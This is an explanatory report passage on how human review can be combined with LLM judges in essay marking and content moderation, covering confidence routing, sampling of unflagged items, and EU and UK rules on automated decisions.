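*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were in tasks that required a decision. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most likely to succeed where people alone outperformed AI alone.

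This standard is strict. If people are right 80% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 88%, the combination counts as a failure even though the AI made the people more accurate. The review is also too old to be strong evidence about current LLM judges. But its main result is easy to explain, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the judge will often overturn correct verdicts, as the second reviewer in the table above does.

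Later work on other decisions shows that people can rely on AI too little as well as too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classifying exam questions by the kind of thinking each requires followed an AI's suggestions and became more accurate. The AI was right 95% of the time, so following it was mostly sensible.

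Evidence from medicine also supports keeping the human's and the LLM's judgements separate. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Combining people's diagnoses with AI systems' was more accurate than using either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. An examiner could likewise mark each essay before seeing the LLM judge's mark. This would prevent the examiner from anchoring on the judge's mark, but it would save no time because the examiner would still have to read every essay.

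### Routing by confidence

Another way to divide the work is to let the judge decide the cases where its confidence is high and give people the rest. An earlier version of the radiology paper by Agarwal and colleagues supports this kind of division. It concluded that, unless radiologists learned to use AI predictions better, cases should usually go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

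Methods for handling doubtful scores are much older than LLM judges. According to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), the essay scorer e-rater withheld scores for unusual responses, and essays went to a second human rater when e-rater's score differed greatly from the first rater's. Developers of more recent systems use answers with known marks to set a confidence threshold, so that the error rate among scores above it stays below a chosen limit.

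Routing low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a judge makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, and people review the 200 least confident verdicts and correct every mistake among them. If 60 of the mistakes are in that group, 40 remain. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, only about 20 are in that group and 80 remain. If the judge is especially confident when it is wrong, reviewers may find almost none.

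Recalibrating the judge doesn't necessarily solve this. The temperature scaling described earlier makes a yes-or-no judge's confidence more realistic but doesn't change how its verdicts rank by confidence, so people who review the 200 least confident verdicts will see the same 200 as before.

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested routing on science answers with seven freely downloadable models. Each model decided whether an answer met a rubric item, and the researchers asked for each verdict five times. All five matched in 89.5% of cases, but about a quarter of the majority verdicts were wrong. Even if every split vote led to a wrong verdict, at least 14 of every 100 verdicts were both unanimous and wrong.

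Asking the models to state their confidence worked somewhat better. Given one right and one wrong verdict, the best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right one a higher confidence about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. But if a school wanted no more than 5% of the automatic verdicts to be wrong, it could automate only about 11–20% of verdicts, even with the best runs, and people would have to judge the rest.

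Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) report better results in *CHiL(L)Grader*, a system for marking short answers that learns from teachers' corrections. It marked 35–65% of the answers automatically, with a QWK of at least 0.80. The QWK was 0.35 lower for the answers it sent to people, so its confidence separated easier answers from harder ones. The two studies' coverage figures are not directly comparable, because a QWK of 0.80 can allow many small errors, whereas every wrong verdict counts towards the other study's 5% limit.

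Stable scores are a particularly weak reason to skip review. In *Mitigasi Bias Large Language Model Melalui Human-in-the-Loop pada Automated Essay Scoring*, Al Hafiz and Amin (2026) simulated routing essays to human review, using 150 English essays by Indonesian students. Each model scored every essay five times, out of 36. An essay passed without review if a model's five scores differed by no more than 2 points and varied little relative to their average. With GPT-OSS-120B, 55% of essays passed, compared with 8% with Qwen3-32B. No person marked the essays, so the 55% shows only that the model often gave an essay similar scores each time. One of the three tasks asked students to describe charts that the researchers deliberately withheld from the models, so both models scored those essays without being able to check the descriptions.

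### Which posts people should see

Moderation systems can use a model's confidence to decide which posts go to human reviewers, either to prevent serious mistakes or to let people judge the posts on which reasonable people disagree. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) found that one confidence score did not serve both purposes. Yadav tested this on 142,658 online comments, using a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Several people had labelled each comment, so the share who called it toxic showed how much they disagreed.

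The model's confidence was almost unrelated to how much people disagreed about a comment. It gave a 96% probability of toxicity to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of people had called toxic. A platform that sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would have decided this one without them.

Yadav then assigned a cost of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one and 0.5 to a human review. If a comment has probability p of being toxic, leaving it up costs 5p on average and removing it costs 1 − p. Review therefore lowers the average cost only when p is between 10% and 50%. The reduction is largest at a p of 1/6, where either automatic action costs 0.83 and a review costs 0.33 less. At a p of 50%, removal costs 0.5, the same as a review, so review has no advantage.

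Compared with random selection, routing by the model's confidence reduced these costs about a third as much as a perfect ranking would have. Yadav attributes this largely to luck, because the model was so overconfident that its "50%" corresponded to a true probability of about 24%, fairly near the point where review is most useful. The calculation treats the reviewer's decision as final, so it leaves out reviewers' mistakes.

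Disputed comments were easier to find by asking the model about six specific qualities, such as threats and insults, and seeing how unsure it was about each. But this method did no better than random selection at reducing costs, and it failed to find disputes in a second dataset on hate speech. A platform would therefore have to decide what it wants human review to achieve, then use its own posts to test the signal that decides which ones go to reviewers.

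Other methods don't use confidence. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) recommends that people decide the marks of students near grade boundaries, where a small error matters most. This is sensible for small errors but can miss large ones. If a judge gives 65 to an essay that deserves 75, the mark is in the middle of its grade band and nobody reviews it.

Any method a platform uses to select posts for human review also determines whose posts have to wait for a reviewer. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) tests a rule that sends a post to review if the system treats a mixed-language version differently from a plain English version. It warns that sending cases to people can create new fairness and workload problems.

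### What remains after review

In the earlier example of a million posts with 10,000 violations, the judge flags 28,800 posts, 19,800 of them wrongly, and misses 1,000 violations. Suppose people review every flag before the platform removes anything, and uphold all the correct ones:

| Wrong flags that reviewers spot | Wrongful removals | Share of removals that are wrong | Violations still missed |
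|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19,800 | 69% | 1,000 |
| 70% | 5,940 | 40% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 1,980 | 18% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 198 | 2% | 1,000 |

Reviewers who spot 70% of the wrong flags prevent 13,860 wrongful removals, but two in five of the remaining removals are mistakes. If they also overturn 5% of the correct flags, another 450 violations stay up. If the platform removes half the flagged posts automatically, using a confidence score unrelated to accuracy, reviewers see only 9,900 of the wrong flags and 12,870 wrongful removals remain.

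A platform can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding posts to their queue for which it already knows the right answer, some with correct verdicts and some with wrong ones. The 70% detection rate used here is an assumption, and the true rate may vary with the rule, the language and how tired the reviewers are.

Reviewers cannot change the last column by checking the flagged posts more carefully, because the 1,000 missed violations are among the 971,200 posts that nobody reviews.

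### Sampling unflagged items

To estimate how many violations a judge misses, people have to check some of the posts it did not flag. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets chosen to represent a full day on Twitter in September 2022. Because the sample was not limited to removed tweets, it could be used to estimate how much hate speech stayed online. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and about 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later.

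The researchers also tested automated classifiers, mostly of the kind that preceded LLM judges. About half the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the classifiers scored highest. Out of a million tweets, reviewers would read those 32,000 and find roughly 1,450 hateful ones, but miss a similar number in the rest. Tonneau and colleagues still favour using AI to choose what people review, because fully automatic moderation either missed much of the hate or, as with GPT-5.1, removed many harmless tweets.

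A small random sample isn't enough when misses are rare. In the example above, about one unflagged post in 970 is a violation, so a sample of 1,000 would have a 36% chance of containing no violations. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, which gives an estimate of 1,000 misses with a standard error of about 310. At the Snapchat moderators' speed, labelling the larger sample would take about 50 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all million posts.

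The platform can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling high-scoring posts more heavily. Suppose the 100,000 unflagged posts with the highest scores contain 800 of the 1,000 misses. Checking 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the others, then weighting the results by the size of each group, reduces the standard error to about 225. Low-scoring posts must still be sampled because they include the violations that the judge confidently permitted. People should label the posts without seeing the judge's verdict, which could influence them.

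A mark that nobody questions is the equivalent of an unflagged post. Students have much more reason to challenge a low mark than a high one. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) cites a study in which students were less likely to notice an automatic grader's mistake when it had marked their answer correct. A school that relied on complaints would therefore find mostly harsh errors, and might conclude that its judge was too strict even if it was just as generous to weak essays. If examiners marked a random sample of essays without seeing the judge's marks, the school could find both kinds of error.

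## Which forms of human review are recommended or required

People can check random samples of unflagged posts and unchallenged marks, decide every case with an LLM judge as a second opinion, decide only the cases the judge refers to them, or step in when someone appeals. Laws and regulators differ on when a person must be involved. England's exam regulator requires a human marker from the start, while the EU's law on platforms requires human involvement only once a user complains.

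### What each arrangement catches

Suppose a university has 1,000 essays to mark. An examiner and an LLM judge would each put 100 of them in the wrong degree class, 50 too low and 50 too high, and they would make the same mistake on 30. Suppose also, optimistically, that anyone who checks an essay gets it right.

| Arrangement | Essays people read | Wrong classes left |
|---|---|---|
| An examiner marks everything | 1,000 | 100 |
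| An examiner marks everything, and a colleague rereads essays where the judge disagrees | 1,140 | 30 |
| The judge marks everything, and examiners re-mark the 200 essays it is least sure of | 200 | 40 |
| The judge marks everything, and examiners check a random tenth | 100 | 90 |
| The judge marks everything, and students can appeal | 39 | 80 |

The judge disagrees with the examiner on 140 essays, because each is wrong on 70 that the other gets right. In the row for the 200 least certain essays, those essays are assumed to include 60 of the judge's mistakes. In the last row, 40% of students with too low a mark are assumed to appeal, along with 2% of other students.

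Of the 80 errors left after appeals, 50 are marks that are too high. The random check corrects the fewest errors, but it is the only one of the three cheap arrangements that lets a university estimate how many there are. Ten errors in 100 essays suggest about 100 in the whole set, give or take 60. A university could combine a small random check with either of the other two arrangements.

### A person decides, with the judge as a second opinion

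OpRaise set out three scenarios for using AI in university marking. The quality assurance scenario leaves the most to people. An examiner and an LLM mark the same work independently, and a large difference between their marks triggers a review. In the example above, this takes 140 extra readings, compared with 1,000 if a second examiner marks everything.

Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exam regulator Ofqual, compares parallel marking with having a person review marks an AI has already suggested. Parallel marking avoids anchoring. Reviewing every suggested mark brings "no efficiency gain", and the reviewer may accept the mark uncritically. Such a review could still be useful for research, since it produces a human verdict on every AI mark.

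In parallel marking, if the judge bunches its marks, as the OpRaise models did, a university that reviewed every difference of 10 marks or more would spend much of its effort on its best and worst students, often to confirm that the examiner was right. Williamson recommends monitoring whether some groups of students have more discrepancies than others, for instance because of language patterns unrelated to what the exam tests.

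OpRaise's advisory board of seven academics and other professionals and three students agreed that human markers must keep final authority over marks, however much a university uses AI. Its members saw value in AI for moderation, sorting and error detection. When an AI and an examiner disagree, they wanted a person to find out why rather than let the AI's mark override the examiner's. Ten people are too few to represent universities in general, but the staff and students in the project's focus groups also thought that AI should never determine the final mark.

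### The judge sorts the work

In OpRaise's "marking assistant" scenario, the AI ranks or groups submissions by predicted quality or by the AI's uncertainty, so that examiners can prioritize complex cases. It might also expand an examiner's brief comments into fuller feedback. Examiners can still mark every submission, in which case the assistant saves them little reading.

The larger savings come when people mark only the work that the judge flags. Williamson's main concern is fairness, because different students' work is then marked to slightly different criteria. An examiner might give 75 to a flagged essay, while a judge that avoids high marks gives 66 to an equally good unflagged one. Williamson also recommends checking that the judge flags the right work and does so equally well for different groups.

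The e-Assessment Association, a professional body that promotes technology in assessment, supports this approach. Its *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI marks had more than 91% agreement with moderated benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses. The system sent low-confidence responses to people and recorded every decision. The 91% figure is hard to interpret because the association does not give the share of responses that went to people or the length of the mark scale.

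Another option is to divide the marking by criterion. In the GCSE writing task described earlier, an LLM could mark technical accuracy (16 marks) and an examiner could mark content and organisation (24 marks). A person would then still judge the part that is hardest to specify. Williamson warns of double-crediting, which could happen here if the LLM and the examiner both rewarded the same well-chosen words.

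Platforms can also sort cases by what is at stake. Meta wrote in March 2026 that people would continue to play "a key role" in its highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. That role could range from deciding each case to approving a batch of recommendations. Sorting by stakes has an advantage over sorting by confidence, because the platform knows the stakes before the judge gives a verdict, but it does little for users whose ordinary posts are removed.

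### The judge decides, and people check a sample

In OpRaise's last scenario, AI is the primary marker of everyone's work, and a person marks a sample or looks at the overall distribution of marks. OpRaise considers this acceptable only if the models improve. It also fits poorly with the advisory board's view, because an examiner who signs off 500 marks after reading 50 essays formally has final authority even though the AI has decided most of the marks.

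A university also needs a plan for when the sample reveals a problem. Williamson suggests that if examiners can explain a wrong mark, they may need to re-mark only the work with the same fault. If they can't, they may have to re-mark everything. In the example above, a check of 100 essays finds 10 errors, and finding the other 90 means reading the remaining 900 essays. A university that has cut its marking staff may be unable to do this. OpRaise warns that once staff and money have moved elsewhere, universities may struggle to return to human marking, or even to collect enough good human marks to test the AI against.

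The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has asked for something similar. Its four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded to Meta's plans in March 2026 in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages that platforms have neglected. But they were concerned about LLMs effectively deciding what people may say without human rights at the core of those decisions.

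They called for regular audits of how the systems perform in practice, with people using the results to retrain the models, and for independent oversight throughout the transition. They also urged Meta to publish its tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), so that the public could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They did not ask for a person to decide every case, and they did not specify an audit size or a maximum error rate.

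The Oversight Board may issue more detailed guidance. On 1 October, its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invited public comments on how platforms should route cases and escalate them to people, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit LLM moderators. The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. That should give it better evidence than outsiders have, though readers may be unable to check its conclusions. As of early December 2026, the Board does not appear to have published its report.

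CyberWell (2026), a non-profit organisation that works against online antisemitism, responded with examples of coded language, such as the juice box emoji, which some users post to refer to Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". An LLM judge that doesn't recognise the code may permit such a post with high confidence. Sending only low-confidence decisions to human reviewers would then miss the post, and its author won't appeal. Reviewers could still find it through a random check or a complaint from a user who understood the code.

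### The judge decides, and a person can appeal

EU law on platforms follows this last arrangement. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, a platform must let users complain about a moderation decision for at least six months after it is made, electronically and free of charge. The right covers decisions to remove a post or make it less visible, to suspend or close an account, and to restrict a user's ability to earn money. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain, so the process can correct missed violations as well as wrongful restrictions.

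The platform must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, reverse its decision if a complaint gives sufficient grounds, and explain the outcome. Article 20(6) requires it to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Most small companies are exempt.

An LLM can therefore remove a post in the EU without anyone checking first, and it can probably help with the complaint as well. The article requires staff to supervise complaint decisions, not to make them, and does not specify how closely they must look at each case. A moderator who reads each post and one who approves a hundred recommendations a minute might both count as supervising, though only the first is likely to catch an error.

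Article 17 supports the right to complain by requiring platforms to give reasons for their restrictions, including whether they used automated means. Without that information, users may not realise that no person has looked at their post.

### Automated decisions and data protection

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions in any field. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

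A degree class probably has a significant effect, because employers and postgraduate courses rely on it, but a mark for one short exercise probably does not. Losing an account that someone uses for their business is much more likely to have a significant effect than having a single comment removed.

Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply to a decision that a human has signed off. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an LLM's mark might count as an automated decision if examiners nearly always confirm it, though the case did not concern education.

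The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new articles allow significant automated decisions more freely than EU law does, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

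Stricter limits apply to decisions based even partly on sensitive information, such as a person's health, religion or political opinions. These limits could matter in moderation, because posts often reveal such information. They might also matter when a psychology student writes about their own mental health, though it is debatable whether the essay's mark would be "based on" the health information.

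Article 22 of the GDPR mentions human intervention and the right to contest a decision. OpRaise describes it as giving students a right to an explanation, but the GDPR mentions an explanation in one of its introductory recitals, not in Article 22. A separate article gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. The practical requirement for a university is much the same, because a student can hardly contest a mark without knowing how the university arrived at it.

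### Marking under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if developers intend them for uses listed in Annex III. Point 3(b) covers systems for evaluating learning outcomes, including when teachers use the results to steer students' learning. The annex does not list content moderation.

An LLM that only suggests marks is still in the high-risk category, even if a human examiner has the final say. The European Commission gives the example of grading and feedback systems for tests, quizzes and exams that count towards a final evaluation, and describes these systems as "proposing grades".

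An LLM that checks marks after an examiner has finished may be exempt under Article 6(3). The exemption covers some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that detect deviations from earlier decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. OpRaise's quality assurance scenario might qualify if the examiner's mark came first, but systems that profile people are never exempt. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) are meant to help developers and users decide how a system should be classified.

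Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and disregard or reverse its output, and the article specifically mentions automation bias. A school or university that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a second examiner or specify how many essays people must check.

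None of this applies to marking yet, because the rules for Annex III systems take effect on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules this year from the original date of 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Some systems already on the market by then will have a grace period, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

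### Exams in England

Ofqual regulates GCSEs, A levels and many vocational qualifications in England, and its rule on marking is stricter than the EU's. Ofqual (2024) confirmed that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work, because Ofqual's regulations require human judgement in marking decisions. It added that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. Ofqual does not count computer marking as AI if experts have fixed the marking rules and the system can't adapt beyond them.

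Gateway Qualifications, a body that awards vocational qualifications, does not allow AI to be the sole marker of a student's work. The rule depends on the definition of an assessor, which *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". A person must therefore also handle the review if a student's school challenges a mark. Gateway applies the rule to work that colleges mark themselves as well as to its own marking.

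Williamson writes that using AI as the "sole or primary marker" would break the current rules. This appears to rule out having AI mark everything while people check a sample. But Williamson writes that how much human involvement is enough remains "a key regulatory question". It is hard to tell from the records whether an examiner read the work or only glanced at each AI mark and approved it. Ofqual is much more favourable to using AI to check human marking.

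Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 and now puts more emphasis on innovation and growth. According to a notice reproduced in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, published by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, the regulatory approach "remains the same". An exam board could not use AI as the only marker of real GCSEs, but the rule does not cover university degrees, mock exams or ordinary classwork, so a company can sell AI marking of mock GCSEs.

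### Academic judgement at UK universities

Universities have their own legal reason to keep examiners involved. In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's complaints process can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA cannot consider the parts of a complaint that concern academic judgement. It can review whether the university followed a fair process, but not whether an essay deserved 62 instead of 58. Courts have also refused to decide what mark a student should have received.

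In Wonkhe, Dickinson argues that AI marking could weaken the protection given to academic judgement. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision does not qualify merely because an academic made it. If an examiner approved an AI's mark without forming a view of the essay, a student could argue that no expert had exercised judgement. The OIA can investigate who or what decided the mark, because that is a question of fact.

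In a case the OIA published in 2025, an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA accepted that the marker's account of marking the work deserved more weight than the result of an AI detection tool. A marker who had started from an AI's suggested mark would find it harder to give such an account.

The argument is plausible but untested. An examiner who reads an essay carefully and agrees with the AI has still made an academic judgement, but this is difficult to prove. Parallel marking would give the university evidence that the examiner recorded a mark before seeing the AI's. A record showing that an examiner approved 40 essays in 20 minutes would support the student's case.

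Losing this protection would be bad for universities but not necessarily for students, who currently have little recourse if an examiner misjudges their work. OpRaise expects that any use of AI in marking may require universities to revise their appeals procedures. It also advises universities to check that they comply with the Equality Act, because the models' errors varied with students' attainment and use of language and could affect some groups more than others.

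### The case for less human review

All these rules assume that a person makes the decision better or fairer, which is not always true. People are slow and inconsistent, and some of the work harms them. The e-Assessment Association points out that exam boards already use double marking and statistical monitoring because examiners get tired and their standards drift. It argues that we should compare AI within a well-run process to the current process, since neither is perfect.

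The case against requiring a person to confirm every decision is strongest in moderation. A threat or a scam does most of its damage while people can still see it, so a correct decision in seconds may be worth more than a slightly better one the next day. Moderators also have to look at violence and abuse for hours at a time. Aswad and colleagues list reducing this exposure among the main benefits of Meta's plan, and Meta gives repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work better suited to AI. If a person had to confirm every removal, moderators would still have to view this material even where the judge is almost always right.

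Delay and harm to reviewers are better reasons than cost not to have people check every post before removal. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and comments in the EU in the first half of 2025. At 18 seconds each, the usual time for the Snapchat moderators in the explanation study, checking them all would take 119,000 hours, or the work of about 140 full-time staff over six months. Videos and posts that need context would take longer, and reviewers would also have to read flagged posts that they decide not to remove. But even several times as many staff would be a modest number compared with the 5,900 people who moderate Meta's platforms for the EU.

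If a platform lets its judge decide, the appeals process matters as much as the judge's accuracy. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 1,000 posts and appeals restore 40% of them, leaving 600 removed. A judge that makes 13% fewer mistakes, as Meta reports for its new systems, would wrongly remove 870. If appeals still restored 40%, 522 would stay removed. But if the platform also automated its appeals and they restored only 25%, about 650 would stay removed, more than with human reviewers. In this example, switching to the judge leaves fewer posts wrongly removed only if appeals restore more than 31% of its wrongful removals.

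The argument does not apply well to marking. Reading essays does not traumatise examiners, and students can usually wait a few weeks for a result. Appeals are also a much weaker safeguard, because students seldom challenge a mark that is too high, and universities can cite academic judgement to refuse to reconsider one that is too low. A university that wanted to rely on an LLM's marks and a good appeals process would first have to let students appeal on the grounds that a mark is wrong.

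Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking in important exams under the right conditions, but finds no general case for its validity on current evidence. The evidence has to be specific to each qualification, its questions and its students. Automated marking is therefore better suited to exams that set similar tasks to similar candidates every year, because the work of collecting the evidence is spread over many sittings. A university module with 40 students and a new essay question each year is among the least suitable settings.
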